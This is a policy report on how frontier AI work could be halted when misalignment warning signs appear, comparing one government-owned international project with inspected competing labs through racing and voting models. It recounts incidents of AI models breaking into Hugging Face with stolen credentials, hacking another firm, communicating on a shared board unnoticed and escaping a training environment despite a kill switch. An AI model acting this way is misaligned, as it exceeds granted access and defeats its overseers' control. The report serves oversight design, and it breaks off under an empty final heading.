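# Halting AI Development on Warning Signs: One International Project Compared with Many Inspected Labs

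## What it means to halt an AI project, and the two arrangements compared

To halt an AI project is to deliberately stop work on an AI model, temporarily or permanently. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable of their day. A few companies ("labs") build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and each has commercial reasons to keep going. The reason for halting considered here is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment in a weak model is a nuisance, but a misaligned model that can break into computer networks or help build its own successor could do great harm before anyone stopped it. Someone must therefore be both able and willing to halt the work.

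Who would order a halt depends on who runs the project and who oversees it. One proposal is for several governments to pool frontier development in a single international project that they own and oversee. Another leaves the work with competing labs and sends in outside inspectors. The weakness of the second arrangement is that a lab that stops alone falls behind its rivals. The international project would have no rivals among its members, but there may be nobody above it with the power or will to stop it. Governments that have staked money and prestige on a project are also reluctant to pause it.

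### Warning signs

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* defines alignment as the process of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. A warning sign is evidence from tests, monitoring or an incident that a model may be misaligned or beyond its developers' control.

One came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking skill, broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, and OpenAI later attributed it to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

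Evidence like this is alarming but not conclusive. A break-in may mean that a model has aims of its own, or that someone isolated a test badly and the model mistook outside systems for part of it. When Meta's Muse model hacked another company during testing by the security firm Irregular, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for the model's internet access, KTVU reports. That may well be true, but a warning sign will nearly always have a milder explanation, and the people with the most to lose from a halt often decide which explanation to accept.

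### What there is to stop

A halt can fall at several points in a model's life:

- A training run. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns from a very large body of data; later stages shape its behaviour. A lab can put off a run that has not begun or break off one that has.
- Use inside the lab. Staff set a new model to work on the lab's own code and research, sometimes well before any customer sees it.
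- Release. The lab has a finished model and keeps it from customers.
- Use by the public. The lab withdraws a model already in use and returns to an earlier one or to none, which is a rollback.

Hearing that a lab has paused therefore tells us little unless we know what it has paused. Holding back a release protects the public from the model as a product, but it doesn't affect a model already working on the lab's own computers. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Outsiders can see when a lab withdraws a product, but they can't see whether a training run has stopped unless the lab tells them or lets them in to look.

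A lab can also apply several of these at once. By late November 2026, Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, fully deploying one frontier model internally, and releasing new models to the public, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. It had also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a new model, during which nobody may use that model to help build more capable ones.

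A waiting period slows development without stopping it, which is now called "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Lawmakers can plan pacing years ahead, whereas a halt on a warning sign comes without notice, on disputed evidence, and perhaps just when the model has begun to look valuable. The distinction is not sharp, because a lab may also stop as a precaution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. A precautionary stop shows that a lab can withstand the consequences of stopping, but it is weaker evidence of what the same lab would do if it found a warning sign.

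It also matters who else stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer halts while its rivals continue. In a coordinated pause, several developers halt together, by agreement or under law. A unilateral pause uses up the developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's current capability.

### The five steps of a halt

Whatever the arrangement, a halt on a warning sign needs five things to happen.

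1. Someone notices the sign.
2. The report reaches those in charge.
3. They decide to stop.
4. Staff and machines carry out the order.
5. The stop holds until the project meets a stated condition.

None of these can be taken for granted. Even a cautious decision-maker can't act on a warning sign that nobody has noticed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on the events of that summer, thezvi points out that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face hack.

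Reporting is a separate matter because the person who sees the sign is seldom the person who can stop the work. Between them there may be managers with a launch date or, in a project that belongs to several governments, a contractor, a directorate and a council of member states. On the decision itself, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A legal requirement matters because a developer that is only willing can change its mind without having to persuade anyone else.

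Even a firm order to halt can fail in practice. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed when an OpenAI model escaped its restricted training environment that September.

The last step, deciding when to resume, gets the least attention and may be the hardest, because the pressure to resume grows with every idle week. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI, but the company that pays for the delay also judges whether it has met that condition. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal for frontier developers, is stricter. Under its scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers are notified and pause related work. They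 all resume only on reaching certain safety thresholds, after analysing the capability and putting precautions in place. The scheme is specific about testing and resuming, but it largely assumes that a developer will pause when its model fails, which is most of what is in dispute.

A halt needs all five steps to work, so it can often fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the halt would work about six times in ten (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are surely not independent. An organisation that punishes bad news, for example, will tend to fail at noticing, reporting and deciding all at once.

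### One international project

The fullest sketch of the single project is *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people can. The governments of several countries would sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee the project, and would hire one or more companies to do the development.

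The international project is more than a large research programme because its members would also forbid frontier training outside it. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above that limit, a member could train a model only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The sole right to train the most capable models is supposed to give the project "breathing space". With no competitor among the members, it could slow down or stop at the critical stage. According to the note, being able to do so would be very valuable, even if each pause lasted only a few months.

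That argument shows that the project could withstand a halt, but not that it would order one. Voting rules, stop switches and the character of the institution affect whether it would. The author names bureaucracy and worse decision-making among the main reasons for hesitation, and has grown more doubtful about the whole idea since first writing the note.

If a capable state stays out, the project is a monopoly only among its members. The draft's founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter for the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China would be invited to join later and might decline, in which case the project would be another competitor to China, and a bigger one than before. WPXI reports that Amodei puts American labs rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.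 If a merged project had a lead of that size, a six-month halt would use up at least half of it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this problem for a merger of Western efforts and concludes that merging would reduce racing between Western labs but have unclear effects on racing with China. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause, but China might respond by centralising and speeding up as well. Governments that had sold the merger to voters as the way to beat China could also find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. The political point is hard to dismiss, although the paper is a self-described rough research note and no merger exists to test its claims against.

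The draft treaty would give states that stay outside a share of the profits and access to some of the models, provided they had not attacked a member or tried to train large models without permission. States that had done either would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would probably not satisfy a state that feared being left powerless.

### Many inspected labs

The alternative keeps the competing developers and adds outsiders who can examine their work. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an international version, in which an organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, and they expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

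Inspectors' powers determine which steps of a halt they can help with. Inspectors who may only observe can notice a warning sign that the lab has missed or would rather not discuss, and can make sure the report reaches its leaders, but the lab still decides whether to stop. In stronger versions, the inspectors or a regulator behind them can order work to stop, including at several labs at once.

The two arrangements also overlap. An international project would need inspectors to check that no member was training a large model outside the project. Ho and colleagues propose both a body that sets standards and a joint body that might build or hold frontier AI, though they intend the joint body mainly to spread AI's benefits and do not give it a monopoly.

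Neither arrangement exists in full at the end of 2026. No group of governments runs a frontier project, and inspection of the competing labs is partial and mostly voluntary. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent experts inside the lab with access close to an employee's, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. A lab can withdraw such invitations. Amodei has outlined a law that would make testing mandatory and, as WPXI summarises it, block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. That would be much closer to the strong version, but it is still an early outline from the head of a company the law would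 cover.

### Ownership or inspection: the argument of 1946

The choice between inspecting a dangerous technology and owning it goes back to the first months of the atomic age. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

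The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from the idea most people had at the time, that nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. It unanimously rejected this idea, at least as the main safeguard. Peaceful and military work involved much the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a nation meant to do with a plant it had every right to run. A single national plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers on the dreary work of looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise what they were looking at.

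Barnard and colleagues gave the most weight to rivalry between nations. As long as nations could carry on the dangerous work themselves, they argued, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a motive to cheat. No inspection system, however ingenious, could cope with this rivalry.

So they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous work from nations. It would own the uranium and the mines, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical tracers and small research reactors, some of them under licence. Inspectors would have less to do, and their job would be easier, because they would no longer have to judge motives. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine that anyone else opens is a "red light" whatever the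 owner says it is for. The Authority would also spread its plants across countries, so that no nation could gain a great advantage over the others by seizing those on its own soil.

Parts of this apply well to AI. Frontier training needs so much computing power that it is hard to hide, which Ho and colleagues think may make large efforts easier to track, and a ban on big training runs outside one project works like the ban on private mines. The point about ignorant inspectors also applies, and embedded evaluators are in effect an attempt to address it without changing who owns the labs. Other parts fit badly, because uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, whereas billions of people already use AI, and frontier models soon become ordinary.

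The larger gap is that the consultants feared acts of nations, such as an illegal mine or a seized reactor. They judged dangerous activities to be far less dangerous when an international body carried them out, which was reasonable for a material whose main hazard lay in who held it. A misaligned model is hazardous no matter who holds it, including its rightful owner. The Authority was to promote atomic energy as well as guard against its dangers, and the consultants only sketched who would restrain the Authority itself. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it, much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies, with the details to be worked out later. The consultants did not ask whether the Authority would shut down its own plants if its own scientists became alarmed. This was never tested, because the Soviet Union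 vetoed a later version of the plan and the Authority never came into being.

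## Formal models of racing and of deciding to stop

The consultants of 1946 blamed the danger mainly on rivalry, and expected most of it to disappear once a single body owned the dangerous plants. Economists and philosophers have since modelled much the same argument mathematically. We can't use these models to predict what a real lab or council of governments would do, but they help separate the conclusions that depend on rivals from those that depend on assumptions about the people in charge. Some of the models concern motive, or whether a developer that could stop would want to. Others concern judgement, or how often a group of well-meaning but fallible people will stop when they should.

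### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Halting on a warning sign would count as a precaution here, since it makes disaster less likely and lowers the score.

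A common assumption is that safety slows development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

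Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and write Δ for the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can still win, but it has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, which comes to s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays whenever

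s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, before the follower has a reason to overtake. Lower safety would only add risk, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at the maximum of 1 if Δ/e is larger.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. The follower would then get 0.2 whether it overtook the leader or let the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it would gain nothing by cutting corners. With this lead, the leader takes every precaution only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

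The model measures the lead on the same scale as safety, so a lead of 0.2 means that the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a follower that took none. Real leads are measured in months, and the model has no way to convert between the two, so the 80% is not a forecast. The general pattern may still apply to real races, with a leader able to take more precautions the further ahead it is and the less each side fears the other. In the model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions at all, however mild their enmity. This extreme result follows from the rule that the best score always wins, which lets a team capture the whole prize with a tiny cut in safety.

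### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit, µ. When µ is high, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
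|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk, and so does more information about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell when a rival is close. But when enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

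In most versions of this model, inspectors who told every lab how far the others had got would make a disaster more likely. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and never reacts to what the others do, which is not how real labs behave.

### Rivals that can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, including to zero. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

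Whether the firms hold back depends on the size of that risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. They define the effective hazard as the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it actually has. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these thresholds, the firms may either race or hold back.

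For α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, those thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both held back. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the outset. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Two firms can therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants, and one of them slowing down doesn't end it.

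Both firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race for good if the other breaks away. If labs can hide a new model until they release it, a firm that breaks away has time to build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, restraint breaks down if this delay is too long. So openness helps here, though Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite. The later result seems the better guide for labs that watch and respond to each other month by month. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay, provided their findings reached the other labs or a regulator.

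Fudenberg and Koh also find a point beyond which the firms won't pause. Two equally advanced firms wait for safety research to catch up when they are only slightly ahead of it. When they are far ahead, they race and take the profits while they last, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present. This result compares both firms waiting with both firms racing, so it doesn't depend on rivalry, and a single owner of the two firms choosing between the same options for the same profits would also race. A project owned by governments would presumably care about more than lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make restraint easier. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a worse warning always makes a halt more likely.

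*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. The loss is shared, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with being beaten. The key difference from Fudenberg and Koh's model is whether one developer can reduce the danger by holding back. In their model the leader can, at least for a while, because the danger depends on the most capable system in existence. But a leader gains very little by waiting if a rival would deploy the same thing a week later.

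In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether racing benefits a country at all. They set out the usual view as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs, in which two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing then gives a country the higher payoff whatever the other does. They reject this ranking because racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would also hit the winner, and because finishing first may not bring the domination that racers hope for. If racing alone were worth less than 3, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. They allow that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. If they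 are right, the main obstacle to a coordinated pause is a lack of trust, which inspectors can help reduce.

### A single team with no rivals

If the model of Armstrong and colleagues has only one team, that team always wins, so its expected value is s, its chance of success. It does best by setting s to 1, so disaster never happens.

This result is weaker support for a single international project than it looks, because it follows directly from the model's assumptions. In the model, a team skimps on safety only to beat its rivals, so a team without rivals has no reason to take risks. The model leaves out other reasons, such as a budget that is running out, a minister who has promised results before an election, or the team's pride in its own creation. It also assumes that the team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is.

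Even a team with no rival may take fewer precautions if they delay the project. Suppose that taking every precaution causes a delay that loses the team a share k of the project's value, and that taking fewer precautions loses proportionately less. The team now wants to maximise s(1 − ks), and its best choice is s = 1/(2k) whenever k is above a half. If full safety would lose 80% of the project's value, the team chooses a safety of 0.625 and accepts a 37.5% chance of disaster. If full safety would lose less than half the value, the team still takes every precaution. The single project therefore keeps its advantage when the loss from delay is moderate, but the advantage gradually disappears as that loss grows.

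The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes impatience from the start. It covers a dangerous period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research (fixed at 5%) and research that makes its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so the risk is lower if the labs take longer. Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which three labs at full speed take 18 months to get through the period and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

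| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule on research for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

Behind these figures is a hurdle that another month of delay must clear. A lab accepts the delay only if it removes enough danger, and the amount it demands is

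Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a success that comes a month later), κ is how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. For three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 percentage points, and much of the rest arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds.

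When N is 1, there is no contest, and the hurdle falls to r, which is 0.25%. The hurdle is the same under the common rule, so some risk remains there too, because the labs would still prefer to finish sooner.

The formula gives the same answer wherever the impatience comes from. If a single project valued each month saved at 0.75%, perhaps because its sponsors wanted results before an election, it would stop slowing down at the point where Gan's calculations put the risk at 12%. At 2.75% a month the risk would be 33%, and at 8.3% the project would behave like the three racing labs. The last line of the table shows that a council of governments with sole control, but willing to accept only a year's delay, could not get the risk below 47%. If one state stayed outside the project and kept level with it, the two-lab figure of 53% would be more relevant, although Gan's calculations are about labs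 within one country.

Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint under a common rule, because the other labs slow down only partway. Inspecting safety work without limiting speed also has limited effect. If every lab had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

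Publication, like ownership, could remove the contest between labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and hold some research back, and what they published would also inform foreign rivals.

Gan acknowledges that all these percentages describe a scenario. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set κ to make them choose that split, so the model can't show that the contest drives real labs. The model's results also depend on delay being useful. If time brought no new safety knowledge, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

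### When well-meaning people misread a warning

In the models so far, every developer knows how dangerous its work is. Real warning signs are ambiguous, and people who all want the right outcome will interpret them differently.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a step that any one of several people could take without the others. One of their examples has twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, so it happens. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, but each has some chance p of wrongly thinking a harmful step worthwhile. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

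1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that somebody acts grows quickly with the size of the group. When the harm is as large as people's typical error, each person wrongly decides to act about 16% of the time, and in a group of four the chance that at least one person acts is about half. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

Carrying on after a warning is a step of this kind. Suppose each decider misreads a true warning 10% of the time and carries on. A single project would then carry on in 10% of cases, but if five labs decide independently, at least one would carry on in 41% of cases.

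The comparison is fair only if the warning concerns all five labs, for example because someone found a flaw in a training method they all used. If the warning concerns one lab's model, only that lab has to read it correctly, and the risk is 10% again. But the 41% figure assumes that no lab has a selfish motive to misread the warning. A lab that would lose customers by stopping is likely to misread warnings more often than a disinterested observer would.

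An agent who knows about the curse can correct for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people mistakenly treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that a rational agent should assume its decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting, and should therefore demand stronger evidence. In their worked example, the evidence that each agent should require roughly doubles as the group grows from two to four. For a lab, this would mean asking what the four that stopped had seen. It might well ask, but it could conveniently conclude that the others were too cautious.

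Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler remedies: share the evidence, hold a majority vote, or let one person decide. Even choosing that person arbitrarily, for example by picking the tallest, removes the group's bias towards acting, though the person can still make mistakes. A single project has one decision-maker by design. Competing labs would have to agree on a vote or accept somebody else's decision, and doing so privately might break competition law.

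One objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have supported him. Neither answer would much reassure an engineer inside a single project who thinks everyone else has missed a warning, because a rule that discourages acting alone also discourages raising an alarm alone.

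### How many must agree to stop

The curse also works in reverse. If a step needs everyone's consent, any one person can block it, so it will happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In a project owned by governments, much would depend on whether a single member could order a halt or prevent one.

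Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had already studied how the structure of an organisation adds up the errors of its members. Their later paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compares three structures. In a hierarchy, a proposal must win approval at every level. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one member approves. In a committee of n members, it needs at least k votes. If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the committee approves is

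the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

Competing labs are a polyarchy for decisions to continue, because the work continues if any one of them approves it. A government project is likely to be more like a hierarchy for decisions to halt, since an alarm has to pass through a contractor, a directorate and a council. If each of these passes on 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, 73% of true alarms and one in 8,000 false alarms get through. Hierarchies are therefore very good at preventing needless halts, but they miss some necessary ones. They are also slow, because each level waits for the one below.

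Now suppose that nine governments own a project. Faced with a true warning, each independently wants to stop half the time. Faced with a false one, each wants to stop 5% of the time. The formula gives these results:

| Votes needed to halt | Halts on a true warning | Halts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 37% |
| Two | 98% | 7% |
| Three | 91% | 0.8% |
| Five | 50% | 0.003% |
| Six | 25% | 0.0001% |
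| All nine | 0.2% | practically never |

The same nine governments, with the same doubts, almost always or almost never halt the project, depending on how many must agree. If any one of them can order a halt, the project stops for nearly every true warning, but also for 37% of false alarms. Requiring two votes prevents most of these needless halts and lowers the share of true warnings that lead to a halt by less than two percentage points.

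Sah and Stiglitz show that a majority is the right rule if members make both kinds of error equally often and the stakes are balanced. The threshold should be lower if members are more likely to miss a good proposal than to approve a bad one, and missing a good one matters more overall. Both conditions probably hold for a proposal to halt on signs of serious misalignment. How much lower the threshold should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If true and false warnings are equally common, the any-one rule beats the two-vote rule only when missing a true warning is more than about 17 times as harmful as halting for nothing. That ratio is plausible for a model that might escape control, but less so for most of the odd behaviour that turns up in testing.

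The default matters as much as the voting threshold. If the project needs six votes to continue instead of six votes to stop, the same governments facing the same true warning stop it in 75% of cases instead of 25%. A rule that ends work unless members vote to renew it will therefore produce many more halts than one that lets work continue until members vote to stop it.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share goals and differ only in their judgement, which is optimistic for governments. A member that disliked the project's direction, or wanted a larger share of its profits, could use its power to stop the project as a bargaining tool. This is another reason to require at least two votes for a halt.

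### Shared briefings and shared mistakes

Almost all of these figures depend on deciders judging independently, which real deciders seldom do. Sah and Stiglitz assume that members can't share everything they know and report only a yes or a no. Nine governments that jointly own a project would more likely read the same briefing from the same staff.

If the governments all follow the briefing, either all of them want to stop or none does. They then halt on 50% of true warnings and 5% of false alarms, whether the rule requires one vote, six or nine. If they all follow the briefing half the time and judge independently the other half, they halt on 75% of true warnings when one vote is enough, 38% when six are needed and 25% when all nine are needed.

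Good briefings can also improve each government's judgement. Suppose that clearer evidence raised each government's chance of recognising a true warning from 50% to 80%, and that their remaining errors were independent. The six-vote rule would then produce a halt in 91% of cases instead of 25%, the same improvement as lowering the threshold to three votes. But whoever writes the briefings then has great influence over the outcome, and in a single project that may be the directorate responsible for meeting the schedule. If its staff describe an escape as a configuration error, all nine governments may well believe them.

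If five competing labs rely on the same tests and the same theory of what the warning means, they tend to make the same mistakes. When each lab has a 10% chance of carrying on after a true warning, increasing the correlation between them lowers the chance that at least one carries on from 41% towards 10%, but raises the chance that all five do from one in 100,000 towards 10%. Correlation therefore reduces the risk if one lab carrying on is enough to cause a catastrophe, but may increase it if avoiding catastrophe depends largely on some labs stopping early and showing the others, or the public, what they found.

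### One inspector over several labs

An inspector who can stop every lab replaces the five labs' separate decisions with one. If that decision is final and the inspector misreads a true warning 10% of the time, work continues after 10% of true warnings, the same as for a single project, even though the labs remain separate.

Work is less likely to continue after a warning if each lab can also stop itself. It then continues only if the inspector and at least one lab both misread the warning, which happens in about 4% of cases (0.10 × 0.41). The figure is 10% for a single project with no inspector and 1% for a single project with its own inspector. In this calculation, adding an independent person who can stop the work therefore reduces the chance of continuing more than merging the labs does.

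The inspector can also raise false alarms. An inspector who does so 5% of the time would needlessly stop the whole industry that often, and after one or two such mistakes the labs would surely press to weaken the inspector's powers. If the inspector may only observe, the figure stays at 41%, except where the inspector's report persuades a lab to stop when it would have carried on.

The 4% figure assumes that the inspector judges the evidence independently. An inspector who relies on a lab's own account of an incident will tend to repeat that lab's mistake. If the inspector misreads a warning only when a lab has already misread it, the chance that work continues rises back to 10%.

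## Who could stop a single international project

The calculation for nine governments showed that a project's voting threshold, and what happens when a vote fails, can matter as much as how cautious its members are. No international project exists, so the only rules to examine are those advocates have drafted. These tend to be precise about who may train a model but vaguer about who may stop one.

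The most specific draft of an international project is in a Forethought working note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". He expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them to give critics something concrete to work on.

### What the United States could decide alone

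Intelsat for AGI ties votes to ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founding members would own a combined 15%. The draft reserves 10% for all countries that abide by its terms, whether or not they join. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

Ordinary decisions need a majority of votes and major ones need two-thirds. In his summary, MacAskill adds that major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the treaty text in his appendix doesn't include this condition. Major decisions include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, how to enforce the project's agreements, how to amend the treaty, and when to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy).

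Starting, pausing and resuming a training run are not on the list. On a plain reading they are ordinary decisions, so the US could make them alone. American officials could halt a run without persuading anybody, but if they weren't alarmed, the other members couldn't outvote them with 48% of the vote. In the earlier example each government recognised a true warning half the time, so under this rule the project would stop for half of true warnings, the same share as if the other eight governments had no vote.

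Deploying a new model, by contrast, requires two-thirds of the votes. The US could block it alone, and so could any group of members with more than a third of the votes or, under the rule in the summary, any four founders. This is a safeguard against releasing a suspect model to the public. But the draft doesn't define deployment, and the term may not cover using a model for the project's own research. If it doesn't, the US could approve that use alone.

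The draft doesn't mention withdrawing a deployed model either. If that counts as a decision about deployment, it too would need two-thirds of the votes, and a minority could keep a dangerous model in use.

Even the two-thirds rule might not restrain the US. Its 52% is a share of ownership, and some of the other owners can't vote.

| Who has votes | American share of votes |
|---|---|
| Every owner | 52% |
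| Every owner except companies, which have bought all of the 23% on sale | 67.5% |
| Founding members only, before anyone else has bought in | 77.6% |

The last line assumes that the reserved 10% carries no votes, but the draft is unclear on this. In the last two lines, the US has more than two-thirds of the votes, so it could deploy a model or rewrite the treaty alone. MacAskill presumably didn't intend this, since he gives the American share of votes as 52%. The requirement that six founders agree would prevent it, and a real treaty would need to include that requirement in its text.

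One clause might allow a halt that doesn't depend on the US. It requires development to follow a responsible scaling policy, a document that sets out in advance what a developer will do when its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. A supermajority of votes would have to approve the policy, which could require training to stop whenever a model failed a particular test. However, enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so if the US disputed the test result, the other members wouldn't have the votes to make it comply.

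### Kill switches in nine capitals

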